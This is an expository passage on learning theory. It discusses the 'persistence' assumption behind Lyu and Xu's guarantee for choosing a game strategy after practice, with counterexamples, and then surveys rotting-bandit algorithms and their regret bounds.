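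The guarantee against mistakes relies on one main assumption, which Lyu and Xu call persistence. Once a strategy's rate has fallen below the target, it does not rise above the target again while the player keeps using that strategy. Before that, the rate may move freely above the target. It may recover if the player switches to another strategy for a while, for example because the opponent forgets a defence they no longer need.

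Persistence is plausible for an opponent who has learned the right reply, but not for one whose play varies for other reasons, such as someone who sometimes loses concentration. Suppose the player's success rate alternates between 0.95 in odd rounds and 0.55 in even rounds. The average is 0.75, so SPAR's total keeps growing and the player eventually uses the strategy. But wins are more common in odd rounds, so a win is more often followed by a round with a rate of 0.55. More than half of the player's choices would be wrong, instead of at most 5%.

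Lyu and Xu give a subtler example. An opponent is one of two equally likely types, and the player wins 25% of games against the first and 75% against the second. Before any games, the chance of winning is 50%. After one win it rises to 62.5%, crossing a target of 60%, although the opponent has not changed. The guarantee still holds against each type separately, so the problem here comes from defining the success rate by what the record implies instead of by the opponent's actual type.

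The result also requires that the opponent never learns when practice ends, which may not hold when the stakes are visible. An opponent who knows that the next game is the final of a tournament could hold back a defence until then, and no secret threshold would help. The guarantee also covers only one use of the strategy. Lyu and Xu note that, for a series of games, a modest advantage that lasts may be better than a large one that soon disappears.

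### Options that wear out through use

In some problems an option gets worse because the player uses it. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) gives the example of an advertisement that becomes less effective each time the same person sees it. Each option's rate depends only on how many times the player has used that option. A player who knew the rates would get the highest total reward over the whole game by always taking the option that is currently best.

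Levine and colleagues estimate each option's rate by averaging its last M outcomes. The regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) improve on this in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*. Their player compares the options' latest outcomes, then their last two, then their last three and so on. The player drops any option that looks clearly worse in any of these comparisons and chooses the least-used of the rest. With K options, the regret is of order √(KT) apart from a logarithmic factor, about the same as when the rates never change.

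Declining rates therefore add almost nothing to the player's losses in that problem, while the possibility of a decline multiplies the practice needed for verification in Lyu and Xu's. The two problems differ in how much a single bad round matters. If an option suddenly stops working and there is no noise, a rotting-bandit player loses one round and then switches, but for a player who has finished practising, that round is the only one that counts.

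Total reward is harder to maximise when some options decline with use and others decline over time. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that always taking the best current option can then do badly, even for a player who knows every rate. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 for its first 100 uses, option B gives 0.9 until round 100, and both give nothing afterwards. In a game of 200 rounds, a player who takes the best current option starts with A and earns 100, because B is worthless by the time A runs out, while a player who uses B first earns 190.
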